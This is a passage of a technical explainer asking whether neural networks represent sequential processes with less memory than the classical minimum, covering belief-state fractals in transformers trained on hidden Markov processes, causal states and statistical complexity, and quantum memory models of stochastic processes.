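# Do neural networks represent sequential processes with less memory than the classical minimum?

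## Sequences, hidden states and what a network keeps of the past

A sequence model's memory is the information it keeps from past symbols to predict future ones. For every source of symbols, prediction requires some minimum amount of memory. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that grew out of the study of chaotic systems, provides ways to calculate that minimum. Neural networks that predict the next word of a text also predict from stored information, though by other means. Since 2024, researchers have been looking inside small networks to compare what they store with what is required under the theory.

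The thing to predict is a *process*, which is a probability distribution over sequences of symbols (called tokens in language models). A run of fair coin tosses is a process, and so in principle is English prose. The distribution determines the probability of every finite string, and hence of each continuation after a given past, but it does not specify a mechanism for generating the symbols.

A *hidden Markov model* (HMM) is a mechanism that can produce such a distribution. It has a set of hidden states, here a finite one. At each step it jumps at random from its current state to another, or stays put, and emits a token as it does so. One matrix per token holds all the numbers: the entry $T^{(s)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a model in state $i$ emits token $s$ and ends up in state $j$. To get the probability of a whole string, one multiplies the matrices in order,

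$$\Pr(s_1 s_2 \ldots s_n) = \pi\, T^{(s_1)} T^{(s_2)} \cdots T^{(s_n)}\, \mathbf{1},$$

where $\pi$ is a row vector with the long-run probabilities of the states and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Infinitely many different HMMs generate the same process, so the number of states in any one of them is a fact about that HMM. Only the size of the smallest is a fact about the process.

Now suppose an observer knows the matrices but sees only the tokens. The best such an observer can do is to hold a *belief state*, a row vector $\eta$ with one probability per hidden state, and to revise it at each token:

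$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(s)}}{\eta\, T^{(s)}\, \mathbf{1}}.$$

The numerator includes every way the model could have emitted $s$, weighted by its probability. The denominator is the probability the observer had assigned to $s$ beforehand, and dividing by it makes the probabilities in the new belief sum to one. The update combines Bayes' rule with one step forward in time.

Such a belief contains more information than a forecast of the next token. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a three-state model that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, in a repeating cycle. An observer who starts with no idea where the model is in the cycle knows, after seeing 01, that the random bit is next. The next token is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the one after it is certainly a 0. After 10, the next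 token is again equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is a 1 three times out of four. The two pasts give the same odds for the next token but different beliefs, and so different odds for the token after it.

### Mess3, worked through

The standard test case in this line of work is a process named Mess3, which Marzen and Crutchfield (2017), in *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, used as an example of a simple generator that is hard to predict. It has three states (1, 2, 3), three tokens (a, b, c) and two parameters, which the later network experiments set to α = 0.85 and x = 0.05. At each step the model stays in its state with probability 1 − 2x = 0.9, or moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. Then it emits the token that matches the state it has arrived in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. For token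 a this gives

$$T^{(a)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.05 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.05 & 0.05 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.075 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0.075 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first factor contains the probability of each transition, and the second contains the probability of emitting a in each state the process can move to. The top left entry of the product, 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, is the probability that a process in state 1 stays there and emits a. The matrices for b and c are the same with the states relabelled.

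An observer who has seen nothing holds the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If an a arrives, multiplying the belief by the matrix gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025). These numbers add up to 1/3, the prior chance of an a, and dividing by that gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second a gives (0.6566, 0.0085, 0.0085), which rescales to about (0.975, 0.013, 0.013). Further a's raise the belief in state 1 only slightly, and never past about 0.989, because the model may have moved to another state on the latest step.

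The effect of a b at this point depends on how many a's came before it. After one a, a b makes state 2 the most likely, with probability 0.59 against 0.36 for state 1. After two a's, a b leaves state 1 the most likely, at 0.54 against 0.42 for state 2. Every earlier token affects the exact belief, though its effect shrinks with distance.

Three probabilities that sum to one are a point in a triangle, with certainty about one state at each corner. Each token maps the triangle into itself. The map for token a sends corner 1 to (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), corner 2 to (0.37, 0.59, 0.03) and corner 3 to (0.37, 0.03, 0.59), so it shrinks the triangle to a smaller one shifted toward corner 1. After any past that ends in a, the observer's belief lies inside that smaller triangle. Pasts that end in ba lead to a still smaller triangle within it, and each further token specified, as in cba, shrinks the triangle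 again. The full set of beliefs therefore consists of three shrunken copies of itself, one per token, and such a set is typically a fractal.

The explainer *Why Would Belief States Have a Fractal Structure* (2024) compares this with the "chaos game", which draws the Sierpinski triangle by starting at any point, then repeatedly applying one of three shrink-and-move maps, chosen at random, and marking the new point. An observer's belief about Mess3 moves in the same way, except that each token determines which map is applied. The Mess3 maps shrink unevenly, and the odds of each token depend on the current point, so the figure is more warped than Sierpinski's. Jurgens and Crutchfield (2020) give the general version in *Shannon Entropy Rate of Hidden Markov Processes*. If all entries of a token's matrix are positive, the update brings any two beliefs closer together, under a measure of distance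 based on ratios of probabilities. A formula due to Birkhoff gives an upper bound on the ratio of the new distance to the old. For the Mess3 matrices above, this bound is 17/19 for all three tokens.

The parameters determine how much of the triangle the fractal fills. At α = 0.6, Marzen and Crutchfield estimated the fractal's dimension at about 1.8 for x = 0.15 and 1.9 for x = 0.05 (a line has dimension 1 and a solid triangle has dimension 2). In every such case, the generator has three states, but its observer must distinguish infinitely many beliefs about which state it is in. For Mess3, these beliefs are also the process's causal states, the classes of pasts counted in the classical theory of prediction.

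### Where a network could keep the belief

A network is trained only on sequences from the process, which don't include the states or the matrices. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the outputs equal the true conditional probabilities.

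A recurrent network, the older design, keeps its memory in a *hidden state*, a vector of fixed length. It computes each new hidden state from the old one and the incoming token, $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, s_t)$, which is the same form as the belief update. Everything the network retains has to pass through this vector. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem from 2001 showing that if the network predicts each next token as well as possible, its hidden state must contain all the information in the past that bears on the entire future. The 0-1-random example shows why. The pasts 01 and 10 give the same odds for the next token, but a network that merged them would make a worse prediction one token later.

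A transformer, the design behind current language models, has no such bottleneck. It keeps a separate vector, called the *residual stream*, at every token position. This description comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The vector starts as a code for the token and its position. In each layer, attention heads read the vectors at this position and earlier ones and add their result to the stream, then a small feed-forward network adds its own. A last linear map and a normalisation turn the final vector into next-token probabilities. Since a transformer can read the current token and all earlier ones in its window at every position, it could in principle compute each prediction from scratch without storing a belief. Shai and colleagues concede that the theorem's implication is "much less obvious" for transformers, so whether transformers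 store beliefs had to be tested empirically.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced *linear probes* as simple classifiers trained on the activations of each layer. To test whether activations $a$ contain a quantity $b$, one fits $b \approx Wa + c$ by least squares over many inputs, with the same matrix $W$ and constant vector $c$ for all of them. Linear probes are still in regular use, for example in *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026), which applies them to the residual stream to look for the hidden nodes of parse trees. But a probe can learn the task itself instead of reading off an answer that is already there, as *Undercurrent* (2026) notes in its survey of the field. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) also stresses that a good fit is a correlation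 and does not establish that the network uses the quantity.

### The fractal in the activations

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a window of ten tokens on Mess3. They ran all possible inputs through it and used Bayes' rule to calculate the belief an ideal observer would hold after each past sequence. They then fitted a single probe from the last layer's residual stream to these beliefs. The probed activations formed the fractal, somewhat blurred but clearly recognizable. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 on coordinates that run from 0 to 1.

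The fractal is unlikely to be an artifact of the regression, even though a cloud of points in 64 dimensions has many possible projections. The probe has only 195 coefficients, and there are 88,572 different pasts of one to ten tokens. Shai and colleagues also fitted the probe on a random 20% of the data and got about the same error on the rest. When they kept the fractal but assigned its points to the wrong pasts, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The shape also sharpened gradually over training, as the prediction loss fell.

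In Mess3, the next-token odds are just the belief, shifted and rescaled. For example, the chance that the next token is an a equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1. This is a weakness in the test, because a network whose last layer held only good next-token odds would show a very similar fractal. Shai and colleagues therefore ran a second process, RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ. Its observer moves among 36 beliefs, many with identical next-token odds. Here the distances between beliefs in the network's activations followed the true distances closely (R² = 0.95) and the distances between next-token odds poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next token alone.

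No single layer contained the RRXOR beliefs, though. The probe had to read all layers together, which gave it at least 256 inputs for a process with at most 2,046 pasts that fit the window, so this fit should be treated with more suspicion than the Mess3 one. The beliefs' absence from the last layer is expected, because that layer only has to predict the next token and can drop other information.

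The fractal is the least surprising part. As *Why Would Belief States Have a Fractal Structure* points out, any system that tracks the hidden state in a roughly Bayesian way will have it, so finding it amounts to finding that the network represents the probabilities of the hidden states linearly. Training produces this linear representation, although a network can solve a task without it. A participant in a 2024 hackathon set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves RRXOR perfectly, and that network does not represent the beliefs linearly.

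Shai and colleagues showed that the beliefs are present but did not explain how a transformer computes them without a running state to update. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later gave part of the answer in *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*. They found that intermediate activations form a different fractal, related to the true one. Simplex (2025), the research organisation that Shai and Paul Riechers founded, attributes this difference to attention, because a head can only add up separate contributions from earlier positions. The first attention layer therefore computes the best belief that such sums can produce, and later layers correct it.

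These results all come from toy processes with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Shai and colleagues point out that for a board game or natural language, the belief vector would have more entries than the residual stream has dimensions. A network that holds such beliefs must therefore compress them. They also took their result as a strong hint that a network with the lowest possible loss needs at least as many residual-stream dimensions as the smallest generative model has states.

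Later work put this sort of limit in doubt. For some processes, the smallest classical model needs infinitely many states, while a single quantum bit is enough. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) report that ordinary networks trained on such a process arrange their activations like the states of the quantum bit. They acknowledge that this "likely sounds paradoxical". A neural network is a classical machine that adds and multiplies floating-point numbers on ordinary chips, so it should not be able to go below the classical minimum. Do networks really represent these processes with less memory than that minimum, and if so, does "less memory" mean fewer states, lower entropy, fewer dimensions or fewer bits?

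## The classical minimum for predicting and for generating

The classical minimum rests on the rule that two pasts need separate memory states only if they give different probabilities for the future. In a process physicists call the *perturbed coin*, for example, a coin turns over with probability 0.2 at each step and then shows its face. The next face matches the latest with probability 0.8 whatever came before, so remembering the last thousand faces gives no better forecast than remembering only the latest. Pasts that end in the same face are therefore interchangeable.

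Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, state the rule as a definition. Two pasts $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent if

$$\Pr(\text{future} \mid x) = \Pr(\text{future} \mid x')$$

for every possible future of every length. The resulting classes of pasts are the *causal states* of the process. Together with the probabilities of moving from one to another while emitting each token, they make up its *ε-machine*. This is an HMM, but one that the process alone determines, so its size is a fact about the process.

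There are two common ways to measure that size. One is to count the causal states. The other is to take the Shannon entropy of the long-run probabilities $\pi_i$ with which they occur,

$$C_\mu = -\sum_i \pi_i \log_2 \pi_i ,$$

which is the *statistical complexity*. The perturbed coin has two causal states, each occurring half the time, so $C_\mu$ is 1 bit. The two measures come apart when some causal states are rare. Loomis and Crutchfield (2018), in *Strong and Weak Optimizations in Classical and Quantum Models of Stochastic Processes*, match them to different situations. The number of states determines the storage for a single run of the model. The entropy is the storage per copy when someone runs many independent copies at once and compresses their states together.

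An observer can always keep track of the causal state from one token to the next, because the current causal state and the next token determine the next causal state. A model with this property is *unifilar*. To see why causal states have it, suppose two pasts give the same probability to every future. They then give the same probability to heads and to each future that begins with heads. Dividing the latter by the former shows that the two pasts still agree about every future after heads has appeared.

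Not every summary of the past can be kept up to date in this way. *Recursive memory for prediction and generation* (Feng and Meng, 2026) gives the example of the number of ones among the last $n$ bits. Storing this count takes about $\log_2 n$ bits, but updating it requires knowing the bit that is about to leave the window. If each new bit is a noisy copy of the one $n$ steps earlier, keeping the count to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of $n$ bits. Any summary that can be updated in this way, not just the state of a recurrent network, is sufficient for the whole future if it is sufficient for the next token. *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* (Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi, 2026) proves this for both discrete and continuous-valued sequences.

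### Why no classical predictor needs less

Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that the ε-machine has the lowest entropy of any classical model that predicts as well as the full past does. Their proof covers every way of sorting pasts into states that loses no information about futures of any length.

Suppose one rival state contained pasts from two different causal states. Its forecast would be a weighted mixture of two different forecasts, and such a mixture has a higher entropy than the two forecasts have on average. With the coin, an observer who lumps heads and tails together can only forecast 50:50, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the next face, compared with 0.722 bits for an observer who keeps them apart. So a rival that mixes causal states predicts worse than the past allows, contrary to the assumption. Each rival state must therefore lie inside a single causal state, apart from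 a set of pasts with probability zero, although a causal state may be split among several rival states.

This means that the rival state $R$ determines the causal state $S$, or $S = g(R)$ for some function $g$. A function of a variable never has more entropy than the variable, so

$$C_\mu = H[S] = H[g(R)] \le H[R].$$

For example, an observer of the coin who remembers the last two faces has four states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. This raises the memory from 1 bit to 1.72 bits without improving the forecasts. Shalizi and Crutchfield also proved that the minimum is unique, so any rival model with the same entropy is the ε-machine with different labels. For predictive models with finitely many states, Loomis and Crutchfield extend the result to a family of entropies that includes the logarithm of the number of states. The same model therefore has both the fewest states and the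 lowest entropy, so classical prediction involves no trade-off between the two.

Relaxing the theorem's conditions can reduce the memory needed. The theorem requires exact prediction of futures of all lengths. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that an observer who only cares about the next few tokens may be able to merge more pasts. The theorem also requires that the past determine the memory state, with no extra randomness that bears on the future. Finally, it assumes that any two memory states are perfectly distinguishable, which need not be true in quantum models.

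### Stored information and shared information

The coin's past contains far less than 1 bit about its future. The measure of this is the *excess entropy*, the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future:

$$E = I[\text{past};\text{future}] = H[\text{future}] - H[\text{future} \mid \text{past}].$$

For an endless future, both entropies on the right are usually infinite, so one computes their difference for futures of finite length and takes the limit. For the coin, knowing the past lowers the uncertainty about the next face from 1 bit to 0.722 bits. Once that face is known, the earlier faces don't help predict the later ones, so $E$ is about 0.278 bits.

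$E$ can never exceed $C_\mu$. The causal state predicts the future as well as the past does, so it can replace the past in the formula:

$$E = I[S;\text{future}] = H[S] - H[S \mid \text{future}] \le C_\mu .$$

The term that separates the two, $H[S \mid \text{future}]$, is the *crypticity*. It is the uncertainty about the present causal state that remains once the entire future is known. For the coin, the present causal state is the latest face, and the future gives information about it only through the next face, which matches it 80% of the time, so the crypticity is 0.722 bits. *Time's Barbed Arrow* (Crutchfield, Ellison and Mahoney, 2009) used the word for a sum that also includes the corresponding uncertainty in the reverse time direction, but the one-way quantity is what matters for prediction.

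The gap between $C_\mu$ and $E$ exists because causal states merge. When the coin shows heads, the next causal state is "heads" whether the previous one was heads or tails, and the rest of the sequence doesn't depend on which it was. The observer had to distinguish the two previous states to make one forecast, but the outcome of that step gives only weak evidence about which it was. In a sequence that repeats with a fixed period, no states merge, and $E$ and $C_\mu$ both equal the logarithm of the period. Riechers, Mahoney and colleagues (2016), in *Minimized state complexity of quantum-encoded cryptic processes*, note that ε-machines without mergers become a vanishing fraction of the total as the number of states grows. For all the others, quantum models can remove part of the gap, but they cannot go below $E$, because all the information the past gives about the future has to pass through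 the memory.

### Generators that are smaller than any predictor

So far the model has predicted future tokens from those it has observed. A generator only has to produce sequences with the right probabilities. It need not be unifilar, so the same state and token can lead to different next states, chosen at random.

Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*, analyse the *simple non-unifilar source*, which has two states. In state A it always emits a 0, then either stays in A or moves to B. In state B it either emits a 0 and stays, or emits a 1 and returns to A. If both options in each state are equally likely, the source spends half its time in each state, so its state entropy is 1 bit.

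Someone who sees only the output knows that the source is in A right after a 1. After $n$ zeros, it could have moved to B at any of the $n$ steps, or it could still be in A. These $n+1$ histories are equally likely, so the probability that it is in B is $n/(n+1)$, and the chance that the next token is a 1 is half of that. This chance is 0 right after a 1, then 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, approaching 1/2. Every count of zeros gives different odds, so each count is a separate causal state. A two-state generator thus produces a process with infinitely many causal states, and *Bayesian Structural Inference for Hidden Processes* (2013) notes that every unifilar model of the process needs infinitely many states.

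The statistical complexity is still finite, about 2.71 bits, because long runs of zeros are rare. The count reaches ten or more only 0.6% of the time. A process with infinitely many states can therefore require only finite memory, if memory is measured by entropy.

The causal states of Mess3 are the points of the fractal, and *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that there are uncountably many. No single point has positive probability, so the entropy of the causal states is infinite. The generator has three equally likely states, so their entropy is 1.58 bits.

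The infinities come from requiring exact prediction. Feng and Meng calculated how much memory a predictor needs if its log-probability for any future event may be off by at most $\delta$. For HMMs whose hidden transitions all have positive probability, including Mess3, $O(\log(1/\delta))$ bits are enough, however far ahead the event lies. The predictor can round its belief after every token because each update brings nearby beliefs closer together, which shrinks old rounding errors.

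They found that generating can take more memory than this if the generator has to be unifilar. A machine with $K$ states has at most $K$ different next-token distributions at each step, and its small errors add up over $T$ tokens. For models with two hidden states, the memory it needs therefore grows as $\log(T/\delta)$, where $\delta$ now limits the error on the whole generated string. The dependence on $T$ disappears if the generator may sample one hidden state from its belief and then run the original HMM from that state. So whether generation needs more or less memory than prediction depends on whether the generator may keep a random choice that its output has not yet revealed.

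### The price of generating exactly

Hidden randomness can also lower a generator's entropy below $C_\mu$ with no loss of accuracy. Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017), in *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, derived the generator with the lowest state entropy for every two-symbol process in which the next symbol depends only on the last one. For the perturbed coin with a flip probability of 0.2, their formulas give a machine with two states. State A always shows tails, and state B shows heads with probability 0.8. After heads the machine is always in B. After tails it is in A with probability 0.75 and in B with probability 0.25, so the chance of heads is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, as required. The machine spends 37.5% of its time in A, so its state entropy is 0.954 bits.

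This is less than the ε-machine's 1 bit, but it doesn't contradict the minimality theorem, because this machine's state contains information about the future that the past does not. When the machine is in A, the next face is certain to be tails, which no record of earlier faces could predict with certainty. The machine has drawn part of the next outcome in advance. Onggadinata, Tanggara and colleagues (2024), in *Ideal stochastic process modeling with post-quantum quasiprobabilistic theories*, call such information oracular.

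An observer of a real coin has no such information and would predict badly by imitating the machine. Suppose that after each tails the observer chooses state A or B by a private random draw and forecasts from that state. Averaged over the draws, the forecasts are correct. But in state A the observer rules out heads, which then turns up a fifth of the time. The logarithmic penalty used to train networks is infinite for even one such miss. Löhr and Ay (2009), in *Non-sufficient Memories That Are Sufficient for Prediction*, proposed a weaker notion of prediction, in which the memory need not contain all the past's information about the future. The models that satisfy it can be much smaller than the ε-machine and are closely related to generators.

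A generator can have more states than the ε-machine and still have lower entropy. Löhr's earlier generator for the perturbed coin has three states, one more than the ε-machine. One state shows either face with equal probability, one always shows heads, and one always shows tails. At a flip probability of 0.45, the generator spends 90% of its time in the first state, so its entropy is 0.57 bits. The two-state generator of Ruebeck and colleagues has an even lower entropy of 0.44 bits. The memory needed for prediction stays at one bit however close the coin comes to being fair. It drops to zero only when the coin is exactly fair, because the two causal states then merge.

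Another way to get a small generator is to build an ε-machine for the reversed sequence and run it in reverse, which generates the original sequence. Crutchfield and colleagues describe a process that takes 1.52 bits to predict in one time direction and 1.85 bits in the other. In the direction where prediction takes 1.85 bits, a generator can therefore use only 1.52.

The lowest entropy of any classical generator is the generative complexity, $C_g$. Every predictive model is also a generator, and every generator's state must carry the information that past and future share, so

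$$C_\mu \ge C_g \ge E .$$

Onggadinata and colleagues point out that researchers have no systematic way to find $C_g$ and know it only for particular cases. The table below lists the proven minimal generator for the coin. For the other two processes, it lists the standard generator, which gives only an upper limit on $C_g$.

| Process | Causal states | $C_\mu$ (bits) | Generator | $E$ (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
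| Perturbed coin, flip probability 0.2 | 2 | 1 | 2 states, 0.954 bits | 0.278 |
| Perturbed coin, flip probability 0.45 | 2 | 1 | 2 states, 0.44 bits | 0.007 |
| Simple non-unifilar source | countably many | 2.71 | 2 states, 1 bit | 0.15 |
| Mess3 | uncountably many | infinite | 3 states, 1.58 bits | at most 1.58 |

By "classical minimum", physicists comparing it with quantum memory usually mean $C_\mu$ or the number of causal states, which measure the memory needed to predict from the past. This is also the natural comparison for a network that reads tokens and has no access to the hidden state of their source. But the minimum is easy to beat when it is infinite. Mess3 has infinitely many causal states, but three belief coordinates that sum to one are enough to specify any of them.

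The claim that a process has no finite classical model is much stronger than the claim that it has infinitely many causal states, because it requires ruling out every finite HMM, including non-unifilar ones. Mess3 and the simple non-unifilar source, for example, both have infinitely many causal states but can be generated by finite HMMs.

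## How quantum memory goes below the classical minimum

No classical predictor needs less memory than the ε-machine, but a quantum one can, because its memory states can produce the right futures even when no measurement can reliably tell them apart. *Occam's Quantum Razor* (Gu, Wiesner and colleagues, 2011) uses such states to build a quantum version of the ε-machine, and proves that it has lower entropy than the original whenever $C_\mu$ is larger than $E$.

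### Qubits, overlap and entropy

A *qubit* is a physical system, such as the polarisation of a photon, whose state is a vector of length one in two dimensions:

$$|\sigma\rangle = \alpha|0\rangle + \beta|1\rangle .$$

Here $|0\rangle$ and $|1\rangle$ stand for two perpendicular directions, for example horizontal and vertical polarisation. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$, called amplitudes, can be negative or complex. A measurement along these directions gives 0 with probability $|\alpha|^2$ and 1 with probability $|\beta|^2$. It leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, so the original amplitudes are lost. Measuring a qubit yields at most one bit, even though describing its state takes continuous numbers.

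The *overlap* of two states is their inner product. Its size ranges from 0 for perpendicular states to 1 for identical ones. A measurement can tell perpendicular states apart with certainty, just as it can classical memory states, but no measurement can always tell apart states with a nonzero overlap. If two states are equally likely and have an overlap of size $c$, the best possible measurement identifies the right one with probability $(1+\sqrt{1-c^2})/2$.

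Overlap also lowers the entropy of a memory. If the memory is in state $\sigma_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, its *density matrix* is

$$\rho = \sum_i \pi_i\, |\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_i| ,$$

where $|\sigma\rangle\langle\sigma|$ is the matrix of products of the amplitudes with their complex conjugates. This matrix determines the statistics of every measurement on the memory when nobody knows which $\sigma_i$ it is in. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and sum to one, so they form a probability distribution. The Shannon entropy of that distribution is the *von Neumann entropy*,

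$$C_q = -\sum_k \lambda_k \log_2 \lambda_k .$$

When the states are perpendicular, the eigenvalues are the probabilities $\pi_i$ and the formula gives the classical entropy. Overlap between the states makes the eigenvalues more unequal, which lowers the entropy.

### The quantum ε-machine

Gu and colleagues start from the ε-machine and assign a quantum state to each causal state. Each quantum state has one component for every pair of next symbol and next causal state, with amplitude equal to the square root of the pair's probability. The simplest way to generate a sequence is to measure the symbol and the causal state, output the symbol, and prepare the quantum state for the new causal state. But between measurement and preparation, the machine holds the causal state in classical form, which takes $C_\mu$ bits. Gu and colleagues therefore give a second procedure that never measures the causal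 state and keeps the entropy at $C_q$ throughout.

Later papers, such as Ho, Takagi and Gu (2021), in *Enhancing quantum models of stochastic processes with error mitigation*, write the model as a single reversible operation $U$. It acts on the memory together with a blank output register:

$$U|\sigma_j\rangle|0\rangle = \sum_x \sqrt{P(x|j)}\;|\sigma_{jx}\rangle|x\rangle ,$$

where $jx$ is the causal state that follows $j$ after symbol $x$. Measuring the register gives $x$ with probability $P(x|j)$ and leaves the memory in the state for the next step. Reversible quantum operations preserve overlaps, so the overlap of two memory states must satisfy

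$$\langle\sigma_j|\sigma_k\rangle = \sum_x \sqrt{P(x|j)\,P(x|k)}\;\langle\sigma_{jx}|\sigma_{kx}\rangle .$$

Two memory states therefore overlap if they can emit the same symbol and then move to overlapping states. In particular, they overlap if one symbol can take both to the same next state. Such mergers also make $C_\mu$ larger than $E$, so Gu and colleagues could prove their result for every process where $C_\mu$ exceeds $E$.

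For the perturbed coin with flip probability 0.2, the two causal states merge whichever face comes up, so both inner products on the right are 1 and the overlap is $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2}+\sqrt{0.2\times0.8}=0.8$. The memory states and the density matrix are

$$|\sigma_H\rangle=\sqrt{0.8}\,|0\rangle+\sqrt{0.2}\,|1\rangle,\qquad |\sigma_T\rangle=\sqrt{0.2}\,|0\rangle+\sqrt{0.8}\,|1\rangle,\qquad \rho=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.4\\0.4&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

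The eigenvalues of $\rho$ are 0.9 and 0.1, so $C_q$ is about 0.469 bits. The best classical predictor needs 1 bit and the best classical generator needs 0.954 bits, while $E$ is 0.278 bits. The coin is one of the few processes for which physicists know the quantum minimum, and Loomis and Crutchfield note that this model reaches it. The saving grows as the coin gets closer to fair. At a flip probability of 0.45, the quantum model needs about 0.025 bits, while the best classical generator needs 0.44 bits and the best classical predictor still needs 1 bit.

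With an overlap of 0.8, the best measurement identifies the latest face correctly only 80% of the time. It gives 0.278 bits about the face, which equals the information that the coin's past and future share. The classical proof relied on recovering the causal state from the memory state, which no measurement can do here.

The quantum model uses less memory, but it produces only a sample of the future. A single copy of the memory gives one next face with the right odds, but no measurement on it reveals that the odds are 80:20. A neural network has to output those odds at every step, and it computes them from activations that anyone can read exactly, so it does not get the same reduction in entropy.

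Palsson, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental quantum processing enhancement in modelling stochastic processes*, built the coin model with photons, storing the memory in a photon's polarisation. They report a quantum memory of 0.05 ± 0.01 bits for a process that requires 1 bit classically. For a coin that flips with probability 0.3 from one face and 0.9 from the other, they measured 0.19 bits for the quantum model and 0.818 bits for the classical one. The theoretical values are 0.12 and 0.81 bits, and they attribute the excess to imperfect state preparation and an imperfect gate.

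To find the entropy, the experimenters had to destroy the memory photon at the end of each step and prepare a new one using classical logic. The experiment therefore confirmed the entropy of the memory states but did not run a continuous simulation on a memory that small. *Interfering trajectories in experimental quantum-enhanced stochastic simulation* (2019) later extended the photonic coin simulation to three consecutive steps.

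### Four symbols in one qubit

In these experiments, the memory was physically a whole qubit even when its entropy was 0.05 bits, because a single coin has two different memory states, and two different states always span two dimensions. As with classical entropy, the saving appears only when many coins are compressed together, at about $C_q$ qubits per coin. Gu and colleagues calculate that ten coins with flip probabilities just above 0.4 have a total entropy below 1 bit.

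A quantum model saves memory in a single run only if its quantum states fit into fewer dimensions than there are causal states, which requires some of them to be linear combinations of others. This advantage is separate from lower entropy and requires at least three causal states.

*Identifiability and minimality bounds of quantum and post-quantum models* (Riechers and Elliott, 2025) gives a simple example. The process has four symbols, and each symbol is followed by each of the other three with probability 1/3. A predictor needs to remember only the latest symbol, so there are four equally likely causal states and $C_\mu$ is 2 bits. The excess entropy is $2-\log_2 3$, or about 0.415 bits, because the past rules out only one of the four possible next symbols.

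With only positive amplitudes, the memory still needs four dimensions. Any two symbols share two possible successors, so their memory states overlap by 2/3, and four vectors with that overlap between every pair are linearly independent. The memory's entropy does fall, to 1.21 bits.

To go further, one multiplies the terms of $U$ by *phases*, complex numbers of size one. These leave the output probabilities unchanged, since the probabilities depend only on the sizes of the amplitudes, but they do change the overlaps. Riechers and Elliott choose them so that

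$$|\psi_2\rangle = |\psi_0\rangle-|\psi_1\rangle,\qquad |\psi_3\rangle = |\psi_0\rangle-e^{-i\pi/3}|\psi_1\rangle .$$

All four states now fit in the two dimensions of a single qubit. Physicists usually picture qubit states as points on a sphere, where these four are the corners of a regular tetrahedron. Each overlap has size $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.577, and the entropy is 1 bit.

The probability of emitting symbol $x$ after symbol $j$ follows directly from the overlaps:

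$$P(x|j)=\tfrac12\left(1-|\langle\psi_x|\psi_j\rangle|^2\right).$$

If $x$ and $j$ are the same symbol, the squared overlap is 1 and the probability is zero. For any other symbol, the squared overlap is 1/3 and the probability is 1/3, as required. The qubit only needs to ensure that the latest symbol does not come next. It does not contain the 2 bits of the classical memory, since no measurement can identify the latest symbol correctly more than half the time.

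Riechers and Elliott show that, for this process, even a model with negative entries needs four dimensions, so every classical HMM needs at least four states, whether it predicts or only generates. Finding such a compact quantum model for an arbitrary process is harder because, as Ho and colleagues point out, nobody has a systematic method for choosing the phases that minimise $C_q$.

### A laboratory saving that a classical bit can match

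Ghafari, Tischler and colleagues (2018) gave the first laboratory demonstration of a dimension saving in *Single-shot quantum memory advantage in the simulation of stochastic processes*, but with a weaker classical comparison. They start with a coin whose probability of flipping may depend on which face is up, then replace every 0 that comes just before a 1 with a 2. The resulting process has three causal states, one for each possible latest symbol, but its three quantum states fit in a single qubit.

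Ghafari and colleagues ran one step of the simulation with photons. They used fidelity, which equals 1 for a perfect match, to compare the measured output probabilities and final memory states with the theoretical ones. All the fidelities were above 0.99.

The three-state classical model they describe as optimal is optimal only among models whose memory is determined by the past. Realpe-Gómez and Killoran (2019), in *Quantum-inspired memory-enhanced stochastic algorithms*, generate the same process with one classical bit. In effect, the bit stores the next face of the original coin. After a 0 the next face must be 0, and after a 2 it must be 1. After a 1 it could be either, so the model draws it at random and stores the result. The qubit therefore has fewer dimensions than the number of states any classical predictor needs, but a classical generator also needs only two states.

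Realpe-Gómez and Killoran also propose a classical way to save entropy on the ordinary perturbed coin. Their algorithm runs many coins at once, stores the faces of only some, and tosses the others again. At a flip probability of 0.2, the stored faces take 0.6 bits per coin, less than the proven classical minimum of 0.954. But the algorithm also has to remember which coins it stored, because the selection must change from step to step. That record brings the total to 1.57 bits, more than storing every face would take. The quantum model takes 0.469 bits, well below the classical minimum.

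### Classical memory that grows without limit

The gap between classical and quantum dimensions can be arbitrarily large. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing quantum dimensionality reduction for non-Markovian stochastic simulation*, study a process that emits ticks separated by random waiting times. The probability that a wait lasts at least $n$ steps is

$$\Phi(n)=\Gamma^n\left(1-V\sin^2\frac{\pi n}{N}\right).$$

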